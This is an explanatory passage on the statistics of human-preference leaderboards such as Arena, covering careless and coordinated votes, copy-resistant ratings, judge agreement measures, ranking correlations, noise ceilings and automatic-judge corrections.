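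Like the random errors considered earlier, careless votes shrink leads without favouring any model. If 10% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 57% becomes 56.3%, and the rating gap shrinks from 49 points to 44. The changes in rank came from chance in one particular set of random votes, in a part of the table where many models had similar ratings. It is unknown how many of Arena's voters are careless.

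Votes cast to influence the ranking distort it more than aimless votes because they all push in the same direction. Each of the three models rose at least four places when Zhao and colleagues assumed that 10% of the votes came from people promoting it. In October 2024, they also showed that a program could get past the live site's bot checks and cast votes. The program voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

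*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest simulated effects, using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. Organised voting, a skewed choice of prompts and adding other models each raised some model by up to 15 to 20 places, though most models moved less. The voting and prompting simulations allowed up to 10,000 extra votes, a tenth of the total. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking, and the same share of Arena's main text ranking, which has more than nine million votes, would be over 900,000. Arena's smaller specialist rankings are easier to manipulate. None of these simulations shows that anyone has manipulated Arena in this way.

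The defences depend on what a manipulator controls. Arena already counters organised voters by limiting votes from each internet address and comparing each visitor's voting pattern with past ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, checks for people whose votes consistently help one model, and limits on viewing many comparisons without voting. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters for a written reason, which might also make careless voters think or abstain. Each of these measures makes voting more trouble, which could discourage the unpaid volunteers Arena depends on.

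Filtering out voters who disagree with the majority is riskier. Zhao and colleagues found that even four committed students often disagreed about answers to open-ended questions, so an unusual vote may be sincere. They think it is more promising to compare the ranking implied by all of one person's votes with everyone else's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models overall. But most Arena visitors cast too few votes for this to work.

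Skewed prompts are harder to detect because each vote can be honest. An operator can group prompts by language or subject and give each group a fixed weight, so that a large number of similar prompts has little influence on the ranking. But the choice of groups and weights changes what the ranking measures.

The simplest defence against added models is to limit similar submissions. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a weighting scheme in which wins by strong models count for more than wins by weak ones. It reduced the largest gain in their simulation from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

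### Ratings that ignore copies

A more thorough approach is to design a rating that copies cannot affect. Ordinary scores reflect average performance, so repeated prompts change them. If a model wins on 60% of 500 prompts, and someone adds 250 copies of prompts on which it wins 20% of the time, its average falls to 47%.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a game between three imaginary players. One player picks a prompt and the other two each pick a model. The model players score when a judge prefers their model's answer, and the prompt player scores when the prompt separates the two models. The researchers look for an equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone. A model's rating is what the first model player would then gain or lose by switching to it. A copied prompt gives the prompt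 player no new option, so it should not change the ratings.

Many games have several equilibria, and the usual way of selecting one lets duplicate options affect the result again. It starts by spreading each player's choices as evenly as possible over the available options. With two options, A and B, each gets one half, but adding two copies of B cuts A's share to a quarter. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of evenness that treats identical options as one, so A keeps its half however many copies of B there are.

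They tested this on 17 models and 500 difficult Arena prompts, adding copies of prompts on which the leader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies added, Gemini fell well down the ordinary ranking, but it stayed first under the new ratings even with 500. Without added copies, the two methods ranked the models similarly.

The method needs a judgement on every pair of models for every prompt, whereas an Arena visitor compares two models on a prompt that may never appear again. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to make these judgements, and they caution that it may have favoured its own answers. They expect the calculation to handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models, while Arena ranks 427. The guarantee covers only exact copies. A developer's variants are usually near-copies, and with those the rankings changed gradually in the researchers' tests.

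The ratings also depend heavily on the few prompts that best separate strong models, and they no longer show how often people prefer one model to another. That is a disadvantage when repeated prompts show what many people need. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that about a fifth of the prompts Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. If thousands of people independently ask for help with the same kind of letter, a ranking of what most visitors prefer should count every request. A rating that ignores copies counts them once, whether they came from thousands of people or from one person trying to change the result.

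## How far individual judges agree

Researchers can test how much a vote depends on the voter by showing another person the same prompt and the same two answers. Bakshi and colleagues point out that each prompt in Arena gets only one vote, so researchers have to collect new judgements of old comparisons to run this test.

The simplest result is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same answer. It can mislead when both judges usually favour the same model, since they would then often agree even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

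kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If one judge chooses model A in a share *a* of comparisons and the other in a share *b*, then

chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two judges agree on 86 of 100 comparisons. If each chose A 57 times, chance agreement is 51% and kappa is 0.71. If each chose A 90 times, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.22.

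### The Arena study

Chiang and colleagues ran this test on Arena's votes with the graduate students mentioned earlier, whom they call experts. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, faced Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo, two much weaker ones. It is unclear from their wording whether they selected 160 battles for each pair or 160 in all. Two experts judged each battle blind and checked the facts.

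Users and experts agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of comparisons in the Llama pair and 79.4% in the GPT-3.5 pair. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no correct answer, where a judge can defend either choice. They estimate the remaining gap between users and experts at five to ten percentage points and attribute it mostly to users' mistakes.

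That gap differs greatly between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, users agreed with the experts about 14 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In the GPT-3.5 pair, the difference was only about one point, and users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. If users' mistakes explain the gap, users must have made far more of them in the Llama pair.

The paper does not give kappas. The ones below are a new calculation from its agreement rates and win rates, and they assume that both sets of figures cover the same decisive votes:

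| Pair and judges | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama: users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama: expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5: users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5: users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5: expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

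The assumption is weakest for the Llama pair. All the win rates are multiples of 1/160, as they would be with 160 votes per pair. The Llama agreement rates are not, so they may cover a different set of votes. Even with 160 votes, each kappa has a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3.

Kappa is low because users and experts usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the users' votes, 89.4% of the first expert's and 86.9% of the second's. Someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo would therefore have agreed with the first expert 89.4% of the time, while real users agreed 72.8% of the time. Such a voter would have matched the experts better than the users did in all four comparisons. So an agreement rate of 73% to 83% is not, by itself, evidence that Arena's users judged the answers well.

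The low kappas do not prove that the judges judged badly, because when one verdict dominates, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was zero.

Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for judgements that mostly fall on one side. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of choices that went to A. This estimate falls as the choices become more lopsided, whereas kappa's rises. For the Arena study, AC1 is 0.61 to 0.76 between users and experts, and 0.87 and 0.73 between the experts, so agreement that looks poor under kappa looks good under AC1.

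Comparing more evenly matched models would have avoided most of this difficulty. GPT-4-Turbo's win rates in the users' votes correspond to leads of about 254 points over Llama and 203 over GPT-3.5. In November 2026, with ties excluded, only 113 points separated Arena's first and 100th models. Users who can distinguish GPT-4-Turbo from a model 200 points weaker may still be unable to distinguish two models at the top of the ranking, so the study provides little evidence about the comparisons that decide first place.

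### Later studies

Several newer leaderboards have repeated the test on a wider mix of models. *BigCodeArena* (2025) ranks models by the programs they write. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, ran the code from 470 of its sessions and cast their own votes. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.72. These agreement rates are only slightly higher than those in the Arena study, but the kappas are much higher because chance agreement was close to 50%. The programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the voters.

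This is better evidence that volunteers' votes can match experts' than the Arena study provides, but it may not extend to ordinary conversation, because a voter who runs two programs can see which one works. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 comparisons from their search leaderboard, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.36.

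Results are similar for long research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the overall Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how models handle emotional conversations, three raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, and kappa for each pair of raters ranged from −0.02 to 0.23.

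A low agreement rate can also come from ties. When a tie counts as a separate verdict, a judge who calls one disagrees with everyone who picks a winner, even those with only a slight preference. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had new people judge 25 pairs of AI agents doing web tasks. The new judges agreed with one another 57.6% of the time, or 83% once the researchers removed ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between one who called a tie and one who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

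*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the largest effect from how ties are counted. Its experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of 600 pairs of reports. The paper puts agreement at 82.9% if a pair gets half credit when only one expert calls a tie. But even half credit for every disagreement would raise the rate to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more generous rule. Agreement rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both treat ties the same way.

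### Taste and error

Two people can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose that, for a particular prompt, 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Two people picked at random will both prefer A 49% of the time and both prefer B 9% of the time, so they will agree only 58% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The majority's share averaged 65.2%, and two people agreed 56.0% of the time. If every pair of arguments had split opinion 65.2% to 34.8%, two people would have agreed 54.6% of the time.

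However, agreement would also be 58% if everyone preferred A on reflection and 30% of voters chose B by mistake. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether voters have different tastes or make mistakes. Asking the same person again can help, since someone with a settled taste should repeat their choice, while someone who made a mistake often will not.

*SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers to scientific questions, tested agreement on 400 comparisons that researchers had already judged. A second expert from a similar field made the same choice as the original researcher 82% of the time. The original researcher, asked again after at least two weeks, did so 94% of the time. If experts disagreed only because their own choices vary from one occasion to the next, two experts would also have agreed about 94% of the time. About two thirds of their disagreement therefore comes from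 lasting differences between people. These could be differences in taste, or false beliefs that lead an expert to repeat the same mistake.

Voters with less training are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), paid participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which used personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A 68% rate would result if each vote had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed mainly in their use of personal information. But the results suggest that many slight preferences are close to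 random, and an Arena vote does not record which preferences are slight.

Another approach is to look for the reason behind each disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public collections of human judgements, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each:

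| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That is probably right for these collections, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. An annotator may have chosen the longer answer because she missed a mistake in it, and someone reading the pair afterwards would see only a difference in length. The last row also counts errors that annotators noticed but weighed differently, so it doesn't measure how often they overlooked one.

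SciArena's researchers reviewed 133 votes from the public and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible and 9.0% wrong. They were assessing their own platform and could see how each person had voted, which may have made them lenient. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, says it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes on Arena. Reviewers who flipped a coin would disagree with about half of all decisive votes, so the 52% is a rate of mistakes only if the company's own reviewers were always right. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly.

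Experts also often disagree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting ties. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Since each group was unanimous on these pairs, a difference in what the groups value or know is a more likely explanation than careless mistakes.

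Most of these differences cancelled out in the totals, and both groups put the six models in the same order. But replacing experts with crowdworkers moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation). For a model that wins half its comparisons, that is about 13 Arena points, nearly twice the gap between the top two models in November.

### What random and shared errors do to a lead

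*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, separates random variation from systematic variation. The distinction matters more to a ranking than the total amount of disagreement does. Suppose a share *e* of voters choose at random, and the rest would give model A a win rate of *p*. The random voters split evenly, so

observed win rate = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2.

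Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed win rate − 1/2 = (1 − *e*)(*p* − 1/2).

If a share *e* of voters choose at random, they multiply every lead by 1 − *e*. With 30% choosing at random, a true win rate of 57% becomes 54.9%. A is still ahead, but detecting the lead takes about twice as many votes. The same formula applies when voters sometimes pick the answer they like less by mistake. If a share *w* of votes are mistaken, *e* equals 2*w*, so A stays ahead as long as *w* is below half. The repeat judgements suggest 80% reliability, which makes *w* 20% and turns a true 57% into 54.2%.

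This protects the order of any two models in their direct votes. The order of the scores is slightly less safe, because voters may be more careless with some pairs than with others. For example, if they read less carefully when both answers are long, some of the leads held by models that write long answers will shrink more than other models' leads, and two models with similar average win rates could swap places.

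Random voting by some users would explain why users in the Arena study gave GPT-4-Turbo smaller leads than the experts did in both pairs. If the experts' average win rate was the true one, about 18% of users in the Llama pair and 27% in the GPT-3.5 pair would have had to vote at random to produce the users' figures. But if the remaining users had matched the experts as often as the experts matched each other, users and experts would have agreed about 83% of the time in the Llama pair and 72% in the GPT-3.5 pair, compared with actual averages of 75% and 78%. Random voting alone therefore fits neither pair well, although with samples this small the differences could be due to chance.

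Unlike random errors, shared errors do not cancel out, so they can put the wrong model first. They also raise agreement. In the earlier example of the letters to the landlord, ten tenants who all preferred the warm letter with the wrong deadline would agree perfectly, and a second panel with the same weakness would agree with them. Only someone who checked the deadline would disagree. High agreement therefore rules out a large amount of random error, but not a shared bias such as a liking for confident or neatly formatted answers.

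*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares users' votes with the choices of three automatic judges in 2,351 battles where each judge picked a winner. All three judges contradicted the user in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with users were independent. With only one vote per prompt, it is hard to tell whether the judges share a bias or the user preferred an answer that most readers would reject. Votes from several more people on the same battles would help to show how unusual the user was. If those people sided with the judges, though, someone would still need to check the facts to rule out an error that people and judges share.

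## How to measure agreement between two rankings

An agreement rate measures how often two judges agree on single answers. A researcher who has built a new way of ranking chatbots usually wants to know whether it puts the models in the same order as Arena does. Judges can differ a lot on single answers and still agree on the order of the models, as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did.

### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

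One way to compare two rankings is to go through every possible pair of models and see whether both rankings put the same model ahead. The share of pairs on which they do is the pairwise accuracy. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938, also subtracts the share on which they don't:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If neither ranking contains ties, then

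share of misordered pairs = (1 − tau) / 2,

pairwise accuracy = (1 + tau) / 2.

A tau of 0.5 therefore means that 75% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Choosing the order of each pair by coin flip would match 50% of them on average, for a tau of 0.

Spearman's rho, the correlation used earlier to compare Elo with Bradley-Terry, works with places instead of pairs. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, then

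rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose Arena ranks six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and a new method ranks them B, A, C, D, F, E. Of the 15 pairs, 13 are in the same order and two are reversed, so tau is 11/15, or 0.73. Four models are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Both numbers look respectable, but the method has named the wrong winner. Other errors produce the same tau:

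| Order from the new method | Tau | Rho | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, F, E | 0.73 | 0.89 | no |
| A, B, D, C, F, E | 0.73 | 0.89 | yes |
| B, C, A, D, E, F | 0.73 | 0.83 | no |

Rho is lower in the last row because A has fallen two places, and squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the table, so anyone who cares about first place should check it separately. Both measures also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Reversing two neighbouring models one point apart on Arena lowers both measures as much as reversing two neighbours 50 points apart, although Arena's own votes may not settle the order of the closer pair. A researcher can avoid this by also reporting pairwise accuracy for only the pairs whose Arena scores differ by more than the margin of error.

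### Right order, wrong odds

Arena's scores imply win rates as well as an order, and those win rates can be wrong even if the order is correct. Tripling every Bradley-Terry score leaves the order unchanged, so tau stays at 1, but it raises a predicted win rate of 57% to 70%.

To test the win rates, a researcher fits the scores to some of the votes and predicts the others, which are called held-out votes. Testing on the fitted votes would be too lenient, because the scores partly follow the luck in those votes. Two measures are common. If *p* is the predicted chance that A wins a vote, and *y* is 1 when A wins and 0 when it loses, then

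log loss = average of −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better for both. Suppose A wins 57% of the held-out votes against B, and four methods had predicted different win rates:

| Predicted win rate for A | Names the right winner? | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | yes | 0.683 | 0.245 |
| 50% | names none | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 49% | no | 0.696 | 0.252 |
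| 75% | yes | 0.760 | 0.278 |

The method that predicted 75% picked the right winner but scores worst, well behind the one that narrowly favored the wrong model. Which test matters more depends on whether a reader needs the models' ranking or their probabilities of winning. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong 99% prediction adds 4.6 to the total log loss but less than 1 to the total Brier score.

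The table also shows why better formulas seem to improve predictions so little. Single votes between similar models are mostly unpredictable, so even knowing A's exact win rate lowers the log loss by only 1.4% compared with always predicting 50%. The gain of about 0.1% that Bakshi and colleagues got by correcting for related models is therefore less trivial than it looks.

Researchers also check calibration by sorting the held-out votes by predicted win rate. Among votes where a method gives the favourite a 60% chance, the favourite should win about 60%. This check isn't enough by itself, because a method that predicts 50% for every vote passes it if A and B are assigned at random. The choice of held-out votes also matters. Setting aside random votes tests predictions for pairs that voters have already compared. Setting aside every vote on certain pairs is a harder test, and a more relevant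 one for Arena, which ranks many models that voters have never compared with each other.

### How the choice of models and reference changes the result

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), Perlitz, Gera and colleagues examined what they call benchmark agreement testing, in which researchers validate a new benchmark (a standard test for models) by correlating its ranking with an established benchmark's ranking. Using results from more than 40 benchmarks, they found that the measured agreement depended heavily on choices that researchers often make arbitrarily.

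One such choice is the number of models. With only a few models, the standard deviation of tau across random selections approached 0.25. Tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included. With six models, reversing a single pair changes tau by 2/15, so it can only move in steps of about 0.13. Rankings of so few models are also more likely to agree by chance. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 98 (14%) have a tau of at least 0.47 with any given ranking. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models.

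A poor method can score well when the models differ widely in ability, because almost any sensible method can tell a leading model from one released three years earlier. Suppose a test includes 20 models in four groups of five, with large gaps between the groups and small ones within them. A method that recognizes the groups but orders the models within each one at random will get all 150 pairs from different groups right and, on average, half of the 40 pairs within groups. Its expected tau is 0.79 and its expected pairwise accuracy is 89%, but it has only a one in five chance of ranking the best model first.

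The same thing happens with real benchmarks. When Perlitz and colleagues compared models with neighbouring ranks, average agreement was lower than among models drawn from the whole range, and the difference grew as they used fewer models. They observe that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. Sampling models at random from the whole range, as they advise, makes results more stable but also includes pairs that are easy to rank. They therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for sets of neighbouring models of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20. Agreement on the top few models matters most for a leaderboard that people use to find the best one.

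The choice of reference ranking also makes a large difference. With 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge, had a tau of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Arena had a tau of 0.87 with MT-Bench but only 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which relied on questions with known answers. A researcher could therefore make a benchmark look better by choosing the reference after seeing these numbers.

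Perlitz and colleagues suggest averaging several suitable benchmarks into one reference. Together with more models and a better threshold for "high" agreement, this cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. The average works well as a reference for a benchmark meant to measure general ability, but less well for a method meant to replace human votes. Most of the benchmarks in the average contain no human votes, so a method could match it closely and still differ from people's preferences.

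A fixed threshold can give conflicting results because the measures run on different scales. Across pairs of benchmarks, Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, was about 0.2 higher than tau. A tau of 0.73 typically went with a Pearson correlation of about 0.84, so the same two benchmarks would fail a threshold of 0.8 on tau but pass it on Pearson's correlation. Perlitz and colleagues propose comparing a benchmark's agreement with the reference to that of other benchmarks, and accepting the benchmark unless its agreement is more than one standard deviation below their average. This helps with the differences in scale, but a new benchmark that matches the reference badly can still pass if every existing one does as badly.

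Ties can change tau without any change in the order. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the accuracy of six models on MMLU had a reported tau of 0.894 with Arena's ranking. That number fits a version called tau-b if the accuracies left three pairs tied and put the other twelve in Arena's order:

tau-b = (12 − 0) / √(12 × 15) = 0.894.

The two numbers under the root count the untied pairs in each ranking. Dividing by all 15 pairs instead would give 0.80, and ignoring the tied pairs would give 1. On GSM-8K, the school mathematics test, the reported 0.086 fits six tied pairs, five pairs in the same order in both rankings, and four in opposite orders. Tau may be this low because a test of 100 easy questions could not separate these models, which is a simpler explanation than that Arena's voters don't value correct mathematics.

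Ties also occur in automatic comparisons, before the models are ranked, when a judge finds two answers equally good. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which checks agreement between benchmarks on eight models, counts a tie with the fixed reference answer as a loss, while other studies count it as half a win. A model that tied every comparison would score 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

### The noise ceiling

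A perfect method would rank models in the order that an unlimited number of votes would produce. Even that ranking would not match Arena's exactly, because Arena's would change if the site collected its votes again. The noise ceiling is the expected agreement between these two rankings. Nobody knows the perfect ranking, but two independent repeats of the same leaderboard are enough to estimate the ceiling.

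If a single round of voting puts a pair of models in the true order 90% of the time, the perfect method agrees with a leaderboard on that pair 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time, a difference of 0.8. Two repeats agree if both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree 82% of the time and disagree 18% of the time, a difference of 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. In general, any pair that contributes *c* to tau between the perfect method and one leaderboard contributes *c*² to tau between two repeats.

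If every pair were equally hard, the ceiling would be the square root of the tau between repeats. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and averaging over them gives a range:

tau between repeats ≤ noise ceiling ≤ √(tau between repeats).

If two repeats have a tau of 0.81, for example, the ceiling is between 0.81 and 0.90.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn from data tables, uses similar reasoning with a sample of datasets in place of votes. In theory, two repeats of a large benchmark disagree with each other about twice as much as either does with the true ranking. At STRABLE's size, the factor is about 1.41, so a tau of 0.81 between repeats implies a ceiling of about 0.87.

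The ceiling depends on which models a researcher compares. The first 100 models in Arena's November table covered 87 points. If they were evenly spaced and each had a margin of error of about 5 points, the figures would be those in the first row below. The second row assumes ten leading models spaced 3 points apart, with margins of about 6 points:

| Models | Tau between two repeats | Noise ceiling |
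|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ten leading models | 0.79 | 0.87 |

A method with a tau of 0.85 on the top ten models would therefore be nearly as good as the data allow, but one with the same tau on the top 100 would still have real room for improvement.

To estimate this without running its site twice, Arena could divide its voters at random into two groups and fit a ranking to each. Dividing voters is better than dividing votes because one person's habits could otherwise affect both halves and make them look too similar. Each half has fewer votes than the full leaderboard, so the halves agree less than two full repeats would. *STRABLE* deals with this by measuring agreement at several smaller sizes and extrapolating.

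A method can exceed the ceiling if its designers tuned it on the same votes, because it may then fit the random variation in those votes. Like any measure of agreement between voters, the ceiling also can't reveal a bias that the voters share.

### Automatic judges compared with Arena

An automatic judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers. It is cheap enough to compare every pair of models on the same prompts, but the cost grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair of 22 models takes 231 comparisons per prompt. Many benchmarks therefore choose one model as an anchor and compare the others only with it, which takes 21.

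Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this shortcut with 22 models and 750 prompts that came from Arena. Of the prompts, 500 were difficult questions in areas such as programming and mathematics, and 250 asked for creative writing. Five judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, about 866,000 comparisons in all. The researchers then used each of the 22 models as the anchor in turn. They compared the resulting ranking with the judge's own full comparison and with Arena's text ranking. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, they found:

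| Anchor | Tau with the judge's full comparison | Tau with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

On average, the shortcut ordered about 5% of pairs differently from the judge's full comparison, but about 26% (roughly 60 of 231) differently from Arena. Even with the best anchor, the shortcut ordered 21% differently from Arena. All the correlations were statistically significant, but significance only rules out the unlikely possibility that the two rankings are unrelated.

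The worst anchor by both measures was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all its rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't help rank them. A prompt separates two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor, which happened 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. If one model wins 55% of such prompts against another, the researchers' one-sided test needs 617 of them to detect its lead. With o3 as the anchor, that takes 1,372 prompts in total, but the benchmark has only 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing an anchor from the middle of the ranking.

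A better anchor would fix only the smaller part of the disagreement with Arena, because the average tau of 0.90 shows that the shortcut mostly reproduces the ranking the judge would have given without it. Noise in Arena's ranking is an unlikely explanation for the rest. Two repeats of Arena would have to disagree on at least 26% of the pairs to produce a ceiling as low as 0.48, and that is far more than in either row of the earlier table. The judge may like different answers from the ones people like. The prompts may also be responsible, because the benchmark concentrates on hard questions and creative writing, while Arena's text ranking includes whatever visitors ask. Collecting human votes on the benchmark's 750 prompts would separate these two explanations.

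### Agreement by question and agreement overall

Gao and colleagues reported much closer agreement with Arena. The six models in their peer ranking were three versions of GPT-4o and three of Claude. The researchers combined the models' rankings for each question with the Kemeny-Young rule and compared the result with Arena's ranking for a related category in two ways. One was to calculate tau for each question and take the mean. The other was to average the rankings over all the questions first and calculate a single tau at the end:

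| Questions | Mean tau per question | Tau of the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Creative writing | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 0.34 | 0.47 |

On individual questions, agreement with Arena was weaker and varied more for creative writing than for mathematics. The overall rankings in the two subjects agreed with Arena equally well, with one of the 15 pairs reversed in each. Averaging over 100 prompts evidently removed most of the variation between single pieces of writing.

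The researchers attribute the weaker agreement on writing to its subjective nature. That is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it. Arena doesn't supply a human ranking for each question, so they compared the judge's ranking on every question with the same overall order of the models. If the fifth-place model wrote the best poem, a judge who recognized this would get a lower agreement score. The low figure for writing could therefore mean that the quality of a model's writing varies more from prompt to prompt, rather than that the judges are worse at assessing it. Subjectivity is also not the whole explanation, because agreement was even lower on the Chinese exam questions, which have right answers.

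The comparison also covers only six models, so the overall figures of 0.87 and 0.73 differ by a single reversed pair, and a random order would score at least 0.47, the figure for Chinese exams, 14% of the time. These results don't contradict the much lower tau in the anchor study, which used more models, different prompts and one judge at a time.

The experiment gives some evidence that combining judges helps. On creative writing, the best single judge had a mean per-question tau of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the combination. Models also tended to rank themselves higher than the other models ranked them. On one set of general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the others ranked it 3.9. Leaving out each model's ranking of itself barely changed the combined ranking, as expected, since it is only one of six judgments of that model. Leaving it out would not remove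 a preference that all six judges share.

### Correcting automatic judges with human votes

A researcher with a large number of automatic judgements and a few human votes can use the votes to measure the judge's error and subtract it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to leaderboards. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate on the small set).

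Suppose an automatic judge gives model A a win rate of 62% over thousands of comparisons. On the 990 comparisons where people also voted, A's win rate is 61% according to the judge and 55% according to the people. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by about 6 points, and subtracting these from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 56%. The full method also multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. If the judge's choices were unrelated to people's, the weight would be near 0 and the result would depend almost entirely on the human votes.

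The number of human votes this saves depends on how often the automatic judge agrees with people. If two models are evenly matched and the judge agrees with a person on 80% of comparisons, then with unlimited automatic judgements and the best weight (0.6 in this case), 990 human votes give the same precision as about 1,550 would alone. At 70% agreement, they give the same precision as about 1,180. An automatic judge can therefore replace a useful share of the human votes but far from all of them, because even human experts often disagree with voters.

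The method gives each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single rank. It first builds a region that should contain all the models' true win rates at once. It then finds each model's best and worst possible ranks by counting the models that are ahead of it or behind it everywhere in that region. Arena calculates its rank spreads in a similar way.

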